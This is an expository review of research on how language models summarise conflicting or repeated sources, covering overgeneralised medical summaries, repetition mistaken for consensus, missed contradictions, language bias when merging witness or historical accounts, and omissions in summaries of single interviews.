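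The table shows the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained at least one of these broad conclusions. Twenty per cent of the original abstracts did.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
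| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models they tested with and without that request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. They speculate that an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. At a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7.

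One study compared models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the models' summaries had almost five times the experts' odds of containing a broad conclusion. Other human writers, such as university press officers, might do worse than the experts because they have more reason to exaggerate.

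The criteria are strict enough that changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as overgeneralising, even when the broader claim is true and cautiously worded. The researchers checked only whether the original made the broader claims, not whether they were justified. The newest of the ten models date from early 2025, and the models differed so much that the rates may not apply to later ones.

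Dropping a qualification, like dropping a dissenting account, makes a claim look more widely true than the sources allow. "Customers find the heater reliable" and "dulaglutide is safe and effective" both leave out the cases that do not fit. But a qualification comes from the same author as the claim, so leaving it out can't be a reasonable judgement about whom to believe. A missing qualification is also easier to detect than a missing dissenter, because a reader needs to check only one document instead of every account.

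The number of sources supporting each account can't fully explain why summaries favour the typical one, because models also drop qualifications when summarising a single abstract. There, the claim and its qualification often appear once each, in the same sentence, so the qualification isn't lost because fewer sources mention it. Models evidently have some tendency towards broad, plain claims even without a majority to follow. If the same tendency affects summaries of witness statements, a model might turn "I did not think she broke" into "she did not break", even if there were only one witness.

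What a model learned in training may be one reason its summaries favour the typical account. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which studies how people and models interpret broad scientific claims, found that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge or consensus. Relying on these can be appropriate, but it can also make a limited result look like another instance of a general rule. The paper also warns about null results, which journals publish less often. Experts who combine studies learn to correct for the missing ones, but a language model may summarise the studies it has without that correction. A dissenting result may therefore be lost before the model starts.

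### The taste for fluent answers

Companies also train language models on human preferences. People compare answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged and complicated ones, and that models therefore learn to leave out the hedges. They cite other studies in which this training made models overconfident or less able to express uncertainty.

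Peters and Chin-Yee infer that preference training also causes overgeneralised summaries, but they did not compare a model before and after this training. Their supporting example is ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a preview and which overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, but it differed from them in many other ways too. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on preferences, and their summaries stayed closest to the originals, so this kind of training does not always lead to overgeneralisation. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that models pick up the habit from scientists, who often overgeneralise in their own papers.

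When accounts conflict, a paragraph that tells one story reads more smoothly than one that explains that two of the nine witnesses disagree, so people who reward smooth writing could be rewarding false consensus without noticing. This inference is plausible, but none of these studies measured the effect. A direct test would give the same conflicting documents to a model before and after preference training, and count how many minority accounts its summaries included each time.

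## Do models favour the claim that is repeated most?

When forty witness statements go into one prompt, the common version may appear thirty times and a divergent detail once. Researchers test whether repetition affects which claim a language model favours by putting conflicting claims in a prompt and varying how many documents support each side. Models often do favour the repeated claim, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the wording of the copies and the information given about their origin. All the experiments below ask for a choice, a verdict or a probability, not a summary. They show which account a model would back if it had to settle the conflict, whereas a summary can report both sides.

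### Two social-media users against a government office

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed about one fact, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose one version. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not know the answer from their training.

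The researchers first showed the tables without sources and recorded the probability that the model gave to answer A. They then named a source for each table and recorded the probability again. Their measure of source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

If the probability of A rises from 50 to 70 per cent when A comes from a government office and B from a social-media user, the preference for the government office is 20 percentage points. Models also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. They averaged the results over 7,440 pairs.

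When each side had one source, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social-media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. An account can therefore lose to one from a source of higher standing even when the numbers are equal, as the *Titanic* seamen's accounts lost to an officer's.

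Schuster and colleagues then doubled the social-media side in three ways to separate a true majority from repetition, keeping a single government table each time. The last column gives the average change in the models' preference, compared with one table on each side.

| Social-media side | Majority? | Repeated text? | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same table twice, from two users | Yes | Yes | 33.90 |
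| One table, with both users named above it | Yes | No | 6.17 |
| Same table twice, from one user | No | Yes | 30.04 |

Printing one user's table twice shifted the models' preferences almost as much as adding a second user with a separate table. In both cases, all 13 models preferred the social-media version. When two users shared a single table, the models still preferred the government's version. A historian would do nearly the opposite, giving some weight to a second witness but none to a second copy. But the models' small response to the shared table may be partly reasonable, because two names above one text could suggest that one user copied the other.

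The models rarely declined to choose. In a variant that had no named sources and included the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 gave that option a probability below 10%, although nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition alone influence them. This moved the answers back towards the government source, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer a prompt with a repeated table as it would answer the same prompt without the repetition. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this cut the effect of repeating a social-media table from 33.2 points to 7.2. In another test, however, the training reduced the model's preference for a government source over an unattributed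 claim from 29.6 points to 21.5.

The models in this study date from early 2025 or earlier and answered without reasoning step by step. Because the researchers made the two versions equally plausible, the experiment shows which source a model follows but does not measure how often it is right.

### Reprints that pass for confirmation

Repeated claims are common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies, using software that compares the five-word sequences in each pair of articles. The software linked 18.9 per cent of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the collection and so missed many copies. The software also failed to link any of 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

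The team labelled 150 of the linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant. Fifty-two were the same news-agency story, 40 were articles shared between papers with one owner, 22 were syndicated pieces, and 9 were mostly reprinted press releases. The other 27 were false matches caused by text such as login pages, and removing such text hardly changed the overall figure. The two Italian newspapers that printed nearly identical reports of Luigi Trastulli's death are an older example of papers publishing shared text.

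The team then asked four models to act as fact-checkers and judge claims about invented people, such as where one of them was born. They tested 80 lies (claims that were false in the invented world) in each condition. Without any reports, the models accepted at most 1 per cent of the lies. The table shows the percentage they accepted after reading different sets of reports.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Ten identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
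|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

The models accepted true claims and lies about the invented people at nearly the same rates, so they could not tell them apart. With only the reports to go on, accepting a claim was not necessarily a mistake. The important comparison is between one report and three copies of it.

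That comparison is less clear than it looks because each report was a single sentence. Two independent reporters might both write that someone was born in Lima, so identical wording is much weaker evidence of copying here than it would be in two long descriptions of a battle. The last column is a better test because the note stated that the reports were reprints of one wire story. Even with that note, Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted far more lies than after reading one report.

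With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies, but it rejected the true claims too. That is also a mistake, because a story from one source should carry about as much weight as one report, and the model had accepted 64 per cent of claims that rested on one report. When the team let it answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning instead of counting the sources. The model also ignored a false note that the copies were independent, so notes about origin could only lower its acceptance in these tests. A model that did this when writing a summary could leave out a true account because every version of it came through one news agency.

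Adding an "Unsure" option also made an effect of copying visible. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer only "True" or "False", three copies raised its acceptance of lies from 64 to 76 per cent, which was not statistically significant. When it could also answer "Unsure", they raised acceptance from 11 to 59 per cent.

More copies did not always persuade a model further. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer lies after ten copies than after three. For phi4, this was partly because some of its long answers reached the length limit before it gave a verdict. The number of outlets also mattered. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies when three copies came from one outlet, yet one user's repeated table swayed the models in Schuster's study, which included a Llama 3.2 of the same size. The first task asks whether a single claim is true, while Schuster's makes the model choose between two rival claims. An effect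 of repetition measured on one task may therefore not carry over to another, even for the same model.

Repeating a lie had less effect on phi4 when the lie contradicted a fact that was likely to be in its training data. Three copies raised acceptance only from 7 to 24 per cent. Witness statements usually describe events that are not in a model's training data, so the tests with invented people are the closer comparison.

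### How many documents change an answer

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested models on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Naphade collected 15,058 paragraphs from the web for and against, about nine for each question. When the four main models read all the paragraphs on a question, their answers matched the side most paragraphs took 68 to 73 per cent of the time.

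In a further test on 200 of the questions, Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents, then added documents that all argued for the opposite answer. In one condition the documents were different web paragraphs, and in the other they were rewordings of a single paragraph. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed and the average number of documents it took to change them.

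| Model | Answers changed, different paragraphs | Documents needed | Answers changed, rewordings of one | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Rewordings eventually changed more answers, but different paragraphs changed answers with fewer documents. With Llama-3.1-70B, different paragraphs had more effect when there were only one or two documents, and rewordings overtook them as the number grew. The averages in the third and fifth columns cover only the answers that changed, so they may be based on different questions.

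Naphade concludes that the models mistake repetition for consensus. That fits the results, but the rewordings may have done better for other reasons. The average question had fewer than five paragraphs on each side, while a model can produce any number of rewordings, so the two conditions may not always have had the same number of documents. Three-quarters of the web paragraphs were also rated as weak evidence in the dataset, and a reworded strong paragraph might reasonably outweigh several weak ones.

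Repetition had less effect when the prompt began with one paragraph for each answer. The models then needed more documents to change their answers, and Llama-3.1-70B responded more to different paragraphs than to rewordings. Smaller models sometimes still responded more to rewordings. One dissenting statement may therefore weaken the effect of a repeated majority claim, provided that the prompt includes it.

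The models were poor at identifying what had influenced them. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26 per cent of 200 questions, compared with about 11 per cent for a random guess among nine documents. A model's explanation of why it followed the majority is therefore not very reliable. Asking the models to reason step by step shifted their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average.

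### The weight that three agreeing reports deserve

None of these experiments shows how much a model should change its answer when a report is repeated. Shao and colleagues used their model of partly copied reports, described earlier, to build a test in which the correct change is known exactly.

The reports are like three clerks' notes of one witness's testimony. Her mistakes appear in all three, while each clerk's own mistakes appear in only one.

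In the test, a hidden state is either 0 or 1, and there are two sources. Each source reads the state correctly with probability *a* and then sends three reports, each of which reverses the reading with probability *e*. Shao and colleagues chose *a* and *e* so that a single report is always right 65 per cent of the time:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = 0.65

They then varied the correlation between the errors of two reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.3, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199. Suppose all three of a source's reports say 1. The probability of this is

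- *a*(1 − *e*)³ + (1 − *a*)*e*³ = 0.387 if the state is 1
- (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)³ + *a**e*³ = 0.135 if the state is 0.

The three reports therefore multiply the odds that the state is 1 by 0.387/0.135, or about 2.87. One report multiplies them by about 1.86, as before. Together, the three reports carry as much weight as log 2.87 / log 1.86, or about 1.70, independent reports.

The researchers described this process in the prompt, including the values of *a* and *e*, and asked four models for the probability that the state was 1. Without any advice about double counting, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but two of 2,976 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation. GPT-6 Luna most often answered with the starting probability stated in the prompt, as if it had ignored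 the reports.

### Counting each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a strict version, which told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how much this instruction changed the average squared distance from the exact answer. A positive number means the answers got worse.

| Correlation between a source's reports | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Weight given by Haiku 5.5 without the instruction | Effect on error, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Effect on error, Haiku 5.5 |
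|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.908 | +0.044 | +0.030 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 2.640 | about +0.023 | +0.007 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 2.177 | about +0.012 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.914 | 0 | −0.030 |

Opus and Sol got worse because they followed the instruction exactly. Suppose that the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, that one source sends three reports of 1, and that the other sends two reports of 1 and one of 0. If the errors are independent, five reports of 1 against one of 0 make 1 about 92 per cent likely. The rule keeps only the earliest report from each source, which lowers the probability to 78 per cent if the second source's earliest report was a 1, and to 50 per cent if it was the 0. An average squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points.

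The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were close to copies, because Haiku had been overcounting them. It also helped Luna when the reports were independent, evidently by getting it to use some of the evidence instead of none. But Luna mostly didn't follow the instruction. Its answer matched the rule's in 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of these the rule's answer was just the starting probability.

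Before testing any model, Shao and colleagues calculated the error that results from keeping only the earliest report. At a correlation of 0.3, this rule has an average squared error of 0.024, compared with 0.009 for treating all six reports as independent. At 0.6 the order reverses, with 0.012 for the earliest report and 0.021 for all six. Giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports, has a lower error than either method at both levels (0.005 and 0.001). Someone who suspects only mild dependence between witnesses would therefore do better to count every statement in full than to keep one from each group.

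The researchers also told the models that copies add no new information and to avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This instruction never raised any of the four models' errors by more than 0.0002, but it did little to correct Haiku's overcounting.

Another option is to remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting claims into real news articles and showing the model one article from each group of copies. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9% for plain reprints, from 67% to 14% for reworded copies, and from 67% to 34% for reworded copies with invented details. The result for plain reprints somewhat overstates the benefit, because the team had used the same copy-detection software to find those groups in the first place.

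This method also led models to accept fewer true claims. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate for true claims fell from 34 to 24 per cent, because repetition had been leading it to accept those too. phi4's rate fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Removing copies made almost no difference when two liars coordinated without copying each other.

To find reworded copies, the software treated a later article as a copy if less than 40 per cent of its names, numbers and quotations were new. This caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17 per cent of real articles that journalists had based on the same source as another article, since journalists usually add details of their own.

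The more serious problem for summarising testimony is that this check cannot detect contradictions. Metales and colleagues point out that a report of a minister confirming something and a report of the minister denying it may contain the same names. Statements from two witnesses who describe the same people and place but disagree about who fired could likewise be mistaken for copies. If the software keeps only the earlier statement, it deletes the later, dissenting account before the model processes it.

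### Knowing that two reports share a source

More capable models resisted plain copying better in most of these tests. Naphade also found that larger models changed their probabilities less when they read documents. A curve fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models implies that the shift is about a third smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 1 billion, though size explained only about half of the variation between models. A model that sticks to what it learned in training isn't necessarily better at weighing documents, and its training won't contain the answer to a question such as whether a neighbour's car was blue.

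A capable model can also recognize that two reports share a source and still count them as two. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical research, where one clinical trial often produces several papers. In one case, the evidence for a migraine drug came from a trial called STRIVE. Given a later STRIVE paper and a paper from a separate trial, GPT-5.5 picked out the separate trial all ten times. But when asked in new conversations to assess the evidence for the drug with the later STRIVE paper added, it marked that paper as independent corroboration all five times.

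GPT-5.5 made the same mistake with two other treatments, although it recognised exact repeats as duplicates every time. The evidence is narrow, since all five runs used the same prompt and there were only three treatments. But the test is relevant to testimony because the later paper had its own title and findings, much as a witness who had talked to another witness would still give a separate statement.

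Krishna and colleagues then gave the models the trials' identifiers and told them to combine the evidence by trial. With two further treatments, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five to zero, and it still gave credit to the separate trial. This instruction let the models use every report, unlike the rule that told them to ignore everything after a source's first report. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the mistake every time with or without the instruction.

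Stating the origin of each report plainly seems to help some models. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagreed, and measured how much each change to the evidence shifted a model's choice. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report shifted the choice by 2.0 percentage points, adding another speaker who passed on the same observation shifted it by 5.7, and replacing the shared observation with a separate one shifted it by 58.7. That replacement shifted the choice by 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol. These prompts made clear which observation each message came from, unlike most prompts in the earlier experiments.

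Even so, a model's behaviour in one test did not predict its behaviour in another. When the same scenarios were arranged differently, whether the reports were independent shifted GPT-6 Sol's choice by only 0.7 points, while swapping the two sources' records of past accuracy reversed its choice every time. Zhang and colleagues did not set a correct answer for these conflicts, so a larger shift isn't necessarily better.

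Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were nearly perfect in Shao's test when the prompt gave them the exact error rates. In a follow-up with 998 cases, Shao and colleagues replaced those figures with a verbal description of the dependence between reports, using one of four levels. Sol then came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 435 cases and Opus in 319, although nobody could have calculated that answer from the descriptions alone. Opus still discounted agreeing reports by roughly the right amount, giving three of them a weight of 1.857 when the exact figure was 1.702. Witness statements rarely include even a level of dependence, so a model would first have to work out from the texts who had talked to whom.

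## What happens when a model merges several accounts of one event?

A model can report a disagreement in its summary only if it has detected one. In the experiments on repeated claims, the question usually directed the model to the conflict by having it choose between two versions or judge a single claim. But someone who asks for one narrative from nine statements doesn't say where the statements differ, and often doesn't know.

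### Conflicts that nobody points out

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, added contradictory claims to real news articles. In one article, they added a sentence in which John Delcroft, the original lead vocalist of a fictional band called Cinderfax, praised an album cover. A sentence added to another article named John Ashwren as the band's original lead vocalist. The team placed the two articles among others in a text of up to 25,000 words and asked 12 models who the original lead vocalist was. Other versions asked for a newspaper's editor, a company's chief executive or an organisation's chairman.

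The question ended with an instruction to give only the full name. Each model answered 2,400 such questions at each text length, and none named both people in more than 1 per cent of its answers. Because that instruction discourages giving a second name, the team also ran some tests without it. The table shows the percentage of answers that named both people.

| Model | Name only, 1,000 words | Name only, 25,000 words | Open answer, 1,000 words | Open answer, 25,000 words |
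|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 37.1 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | under 0.1 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.4 |

GPT-5.2 gave a single name almost two-thirds of the time, even with an open question and a text that takes a few minutes to read. Some of the pairs are not strict contradictions, since a company can have two chief executives in succession, but a reader would still want both names.

The models that can reason before answering did so at their lowest setting. More reasoning and a clearer task probably help. Östling and Kurfalı cite Lovering and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models caught about 60 per cent of planted contradictions when the prompt told them to look. Aghaebe and colleagues found that GPT-5 represented film critics' disagreements reasonably well, but critics' verdicts on a film's script or acting are the main subject of their reviews. In the Cinderfax texts, each version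 appears once, in passing, in an article about something else. A divergent detail in a witness statement is often just as easy to overlook.

### The language a witness speaks

Each of these texts mixed articles in two languages, chosen from Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. The team ran every text again with the languages of the two key articles swapped. A model that names Delcroft when his article is in English, and Ashwren when Ashwren's article is in English, is choosing by language. In the long texts, GPT-5.2 picked the English version over the Russian one both before and after the swap 80 times, and the Russian over the English 6 times.

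The paper concludes that language decided at most about a tenth of the models' choices, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. The paper assumes 1,200 comparisons for each pair of languages, while the design yields 120 per pair and 1,200 across all ten pairs. Language therefore decided 86 of GPT-5.2's 120 choices between English and Russian, and 649 of its 1,200 choices overall.

As a group, the models favoured every other language over Russian, although they had no comparable trouble finding the same facts in texts wholly in Russian. In comparisons involving Russian where language decided the choice, GPT-5.2 took the Russian version 67 per cent of the time when the question was in Russian and 20 per cent when it was in English. An inquiry that puts statements in several languages into one prompt could therefore lose a witness's account because of the language she spoke. Translating every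 statement into one language first would avoid this bias, though the models also failed to mention the conflict when the texts were all in one language.

### Asking whether the documents conflict

A user can also ask a model directly whether a set of documents contains a contradiction. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) tested this on 1,867 cases, made by having a language model write contradictions into some sets of documents and leave others unchanged. Claude 3 Sonnet did best when the prompt told it to think step by step. When it reported a conflict it was right 95 per cent of the time, but it found only 57 per cent of the conflicts. Without the step-by-step instruction it found 30 per cent. The same instruction reduced the share that Llama 3.3 70B found from 54 per cent to 20 per cent.

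With step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet detected 83 per cent of contradictions between two documents but only about 45 per cent of those inside a single document. A model may therefore be less likely to detect a witness contradicting himself, as Larry Boatner did in *Smith v. Cain*, than two witnesses contradicting each other. Most of the models also detected a contradiction more often when it concerned a document's most important sentence than its least important one. This is a weakness when summarising testimony, where a detail such as the colour of a jacket can matter more than the main story.

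Two human annotators also missed conflicts when they read 140 cases with planted contradictions. They marked 84 of the 100 in which a document contradicted itself or another document, but only 17 of the 40 in which a third document was supposed to make two others incompatible. Flaws in the test may explain some of those misses, since the paper's example of the three-document kind prints the same text as both the first and the second document, so the models' true detection rates may be somewhat higher than reported. The models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better.

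### Recognising a conflict is easier than finding one

Telling whether two given sentences conflict is much easier than finding the conflicting sentences in two long accounts. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, measured this difference with about 22,500 pairs of texts on the same event or subject. Some pairs were news reports, and others were two referees' reviews of one academic paper. The models had to list the clauses that the two texts shared, those on which they conflicted, and those that appeared in only one text.

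Five models also did two easier tasks. In one, the model labeled a single pair of clauses as conflicting or not. In the other, it received all the clauses involved in conflicts and only had to match them up. The scores below are F1 scores for conflicts, out of 100, which fall when a model lists wrong items or misses right ones.

| Model | Judge one given pair | Match up given clauses | Find conflicts in the full texts |
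|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 75.1 | 46.5 | 18.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.5 | 79.4 | 30.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 74.9 | 48.6 |

Part of the drop reflects a harder task. Random guessing would score about 50 on a yes-or-no question if half the pairs conflicted, but almost nothing on the full texts. An analysis of 300 of Gemma's errors across all the full-text tasks also suggests that misjudging the relation between clauses was rarely the cause. In only 5.7 per cent of the errors did the model find the right pair of clauses and mislabel it. Far more often it missed a clause or a pair, linked the wrong clauses, or copied the wrong stretch of text.

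In 15 per cent of the errors, the model labelled a clause as unique to one text although the other text covered the same point. If a model merging accounts treats "the car was green" as an extra detail instead of a contradiction of "the car was blue", the merged text may describe both cars, paragraphs apart, without mentioning that witnesses disagreed about one car.

Searching by embedding did not solve the problem. For each sentence in one text, the researchers retrieved the most similar sentence in the other. This found the matching sentence 63 per cent of the time when the two texts agreed, but only 37 per cent of the time when they conflicted. Retrieving the five most similar sentences raised the figures to 92 and 80 per cent. "The ship broke in two" and "the ship did not break in two" have similar embeddings, but people who disagree seldom use such similar wording.

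Models scored much higher on unique clauses, with Gemma at about 76. This does not show that a model can identify which details come from only one source, because most clauses were unique. An average pair of texts had 8 shared pairs of clauses, 2 conflicting pairs, and 19 or 20 unique clauses on each side. A program that copied out every clause of one text and labeled them all unique would be right about two thirds of the time and miss no unique clauses, for a score of roughly 80.

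Training Qwen-3-8B on the task, with about 17,000 pairs of texts, raised its best score on conflicts from 22.7 to 50.8, slightly above that of the much larger Gemma. A quarter of the examples gave most of the gain. Language models had produced the reference answers, and human checkers agreed with between 83 and 96 per cent of them, least often on conflicts, so even a flawless reader would not have scored 100. The team tested only open models of up to 35 billion parameters, with their built-in reasoning switched off.

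### The longest gospel account

After aligning the accounts, a model must select what to include in the merged text. Finger and colleagues built a benchmark for this task from the four gospels' accounts of the last week of Jesus's life. It divides the week into 169 events in a fixed order, taken from an existing harmony of the gospels, and uses a handmade text that combines all four accounts as the reference. For each event, the systems they compared copy one gospel's account whole, and none of them contains a language model.

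The table compares ways of choosing an account. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the result and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come between them. The last column shows how often the system picked the account closest to the reference, across 88 events that at least two gospels describe.

| Rule for choosing | ROUGE-L | Closest account chosen |
|---|---|---|
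| Most central sentences, with no list of events | 0.206 | – |
| An account at random | 0.813 | 0.372 |
| The account most similar to the others of the same event | 0.818 | 0.375 |
| The most central account in a network of all events | 0.846 | 0.489 |
| The longest account | 0.947 | 0.648 |

LexRank ranks sentences by their resemblance to other sentences. Without a list of events, it put the preparations for Jesus's entry into Jerusalem after his arrest. For systems that had the list, choosing the most typical account of each event was hardly better than choosing one at random, because accounts of the same event resemble one another about equally. The longest account was closest to the reference in 57 of the 88 events, and the most typical account in 43.

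Choosing the longest account works best because the reference includes details from every gospel, and a longer account usually has more of them. This is a reason not to choose the most typical account if the goal is to keep unique details, but choosing the longest still discards everything found only in the shorter ones. When Jesus is arrested, someone cuts off the ear of the high priest's servant. Only John names the attacker as Peter and the servant as Malchus, only Luke has Jesus heal the ear, and only Mark mentions a young man who fled naked. A program that copies one gospel's account of the arrest loses the details unique to the others, so keeping them all requires combining the accounts.

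Whole events were lost less often than details. Of the 169 events, 72 appear in only one account, such as Jesus's appearance before Herod, which only Luke reports. Every system that had the list of events included these, because the list required an entry for each. Investigators would first have to compile such a list from witness statements, and the events they would be most likely to miss are those that only one witness reports.

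The benchmark also avoids the harder problem of contradiction. Finger and colleagues chose the gospels partly because, within the chronology they adopted, the accounts complement each other without significant factual conflict. But choosing a chronology can settle a conflict without acknowledging it. Matthew, Mark and Luke make the Last Supper a Passover meal, while in John the Passover meal is still to come on the morning of Jesus's trial before Pilate. Anyone putting these accounts on a single timeline has to choose between them or explain the difference away.

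The researchers do not expect the longest-account rule to work where accounts clash, as in breaking news or legal depositions. A long, detailed statement may come from the best observer or from a practised liar. The paper's first version credited the network method with the results of the longest-account rule, an error the revision corrects.

### Two versions of a night attack

Rival accounts of a battle can test more directly how a model handles contradiction. In 1462 Vlad the Impaler, the ruler of Wallachia, attacked the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II's camp at night near Târgoviște, in what is now Romania. Romanian accounts describe the attack as a victory, while Turkish accounts describe it as a failed attempt to assassinate the sultan.

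In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles on the attack, used a language model to pair those that conflicted, and had a model summarise them under four prompts. Another instance of a language model then scored each summary from 0 to 1 on neutrality (presenting both traditions without endorsing either) and conflict preservation (keeping the disagreement visible).

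| Prompt | Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | Write a diplomatic report that both sides could accept | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Academic | Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | Keep the conflict, say which source claims what, and do not resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Given the plain request, the model tended to settle disputed points, such as whether the attack succeeded, by taking one side's version. This silent resolution happened with only two sources, so neither side had a majority. The mediator and academic prompts did not tell the model to preserve the conflict, but their summaries preserved it just as well as the adversarial ones, apparently because a hint about the kind of text or its readers was enough.

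These scores cover one event and come from a single LLM judge. The adversarial prompt nearly describes what the judge was told to reward, so its perfect scores are unsurprising. The paper doesn't clearly identify the model that wrote the summaries. Most importantly, the model received conflicting claims that were already extracted and paired, a step that the models in Hossain and Karmaker's tests did badly. The study shows that a model can present a conflict fairly when given the paired claims, though even then the default prompt may not be enough.

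A summary can get a perfect score for neutrality and still be false. Creanga and colleagues distinguish questions of interpretation, such as whether a war was justified, from questions of fact, such as the number of dead. They consider factual disagreements worth reporting but do not treat conflicting figures as equally credible. They also warn against false balance, in which a plainly pseudohistorical account is given the same standing as a sound one.

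The accounts may also never appear in the same prompt. The team compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on another battle, at Posada in 1330. Only 2 of the articles' 119 citations were to sources that more than one edition used, and 91 per cent of the Romanian edition's citations supported the Romanian version. A model that retrieves articles in one language could report a consensus that holds only among the historians of one country.

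### Summaries of one testimony at a time

A detail can also disappear before merging, when software summarises each long statement separately. Researchers have studied this stage with real testimony, but none of these studies combined accounts from different witnesses.

Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had three small open models summarise 154 interviews, averaging about 3,500 words, in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. They used open models because privacy rules prohibited models that run on a company's servers. Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and assessed the summaries. The models consistently left out the death of one interviewee's brother, and they omitted another woman's long account of being molested as a child. One man had described early success at school and the family problems behind his later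 addiction, but a summary said his whole life had revolved around addiction. A Black interviewee had grown up with few good experiences of white people, and one summary said he or she had a "hatred for white people".

Repetition across speakers can't explain these losses, because each summary covered only one speaker. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models avoid mentioning the abuse, but they did not test this. The prompt may also have contributed, since it asked for a summary of how the person finds meaning in life and a list of their core values. The most common values listed were "resilience", "family" and "personal growth". An inquiry into abuse at a children's home that used such a prompt to summarise its statements could lose the events it was set up to examine.

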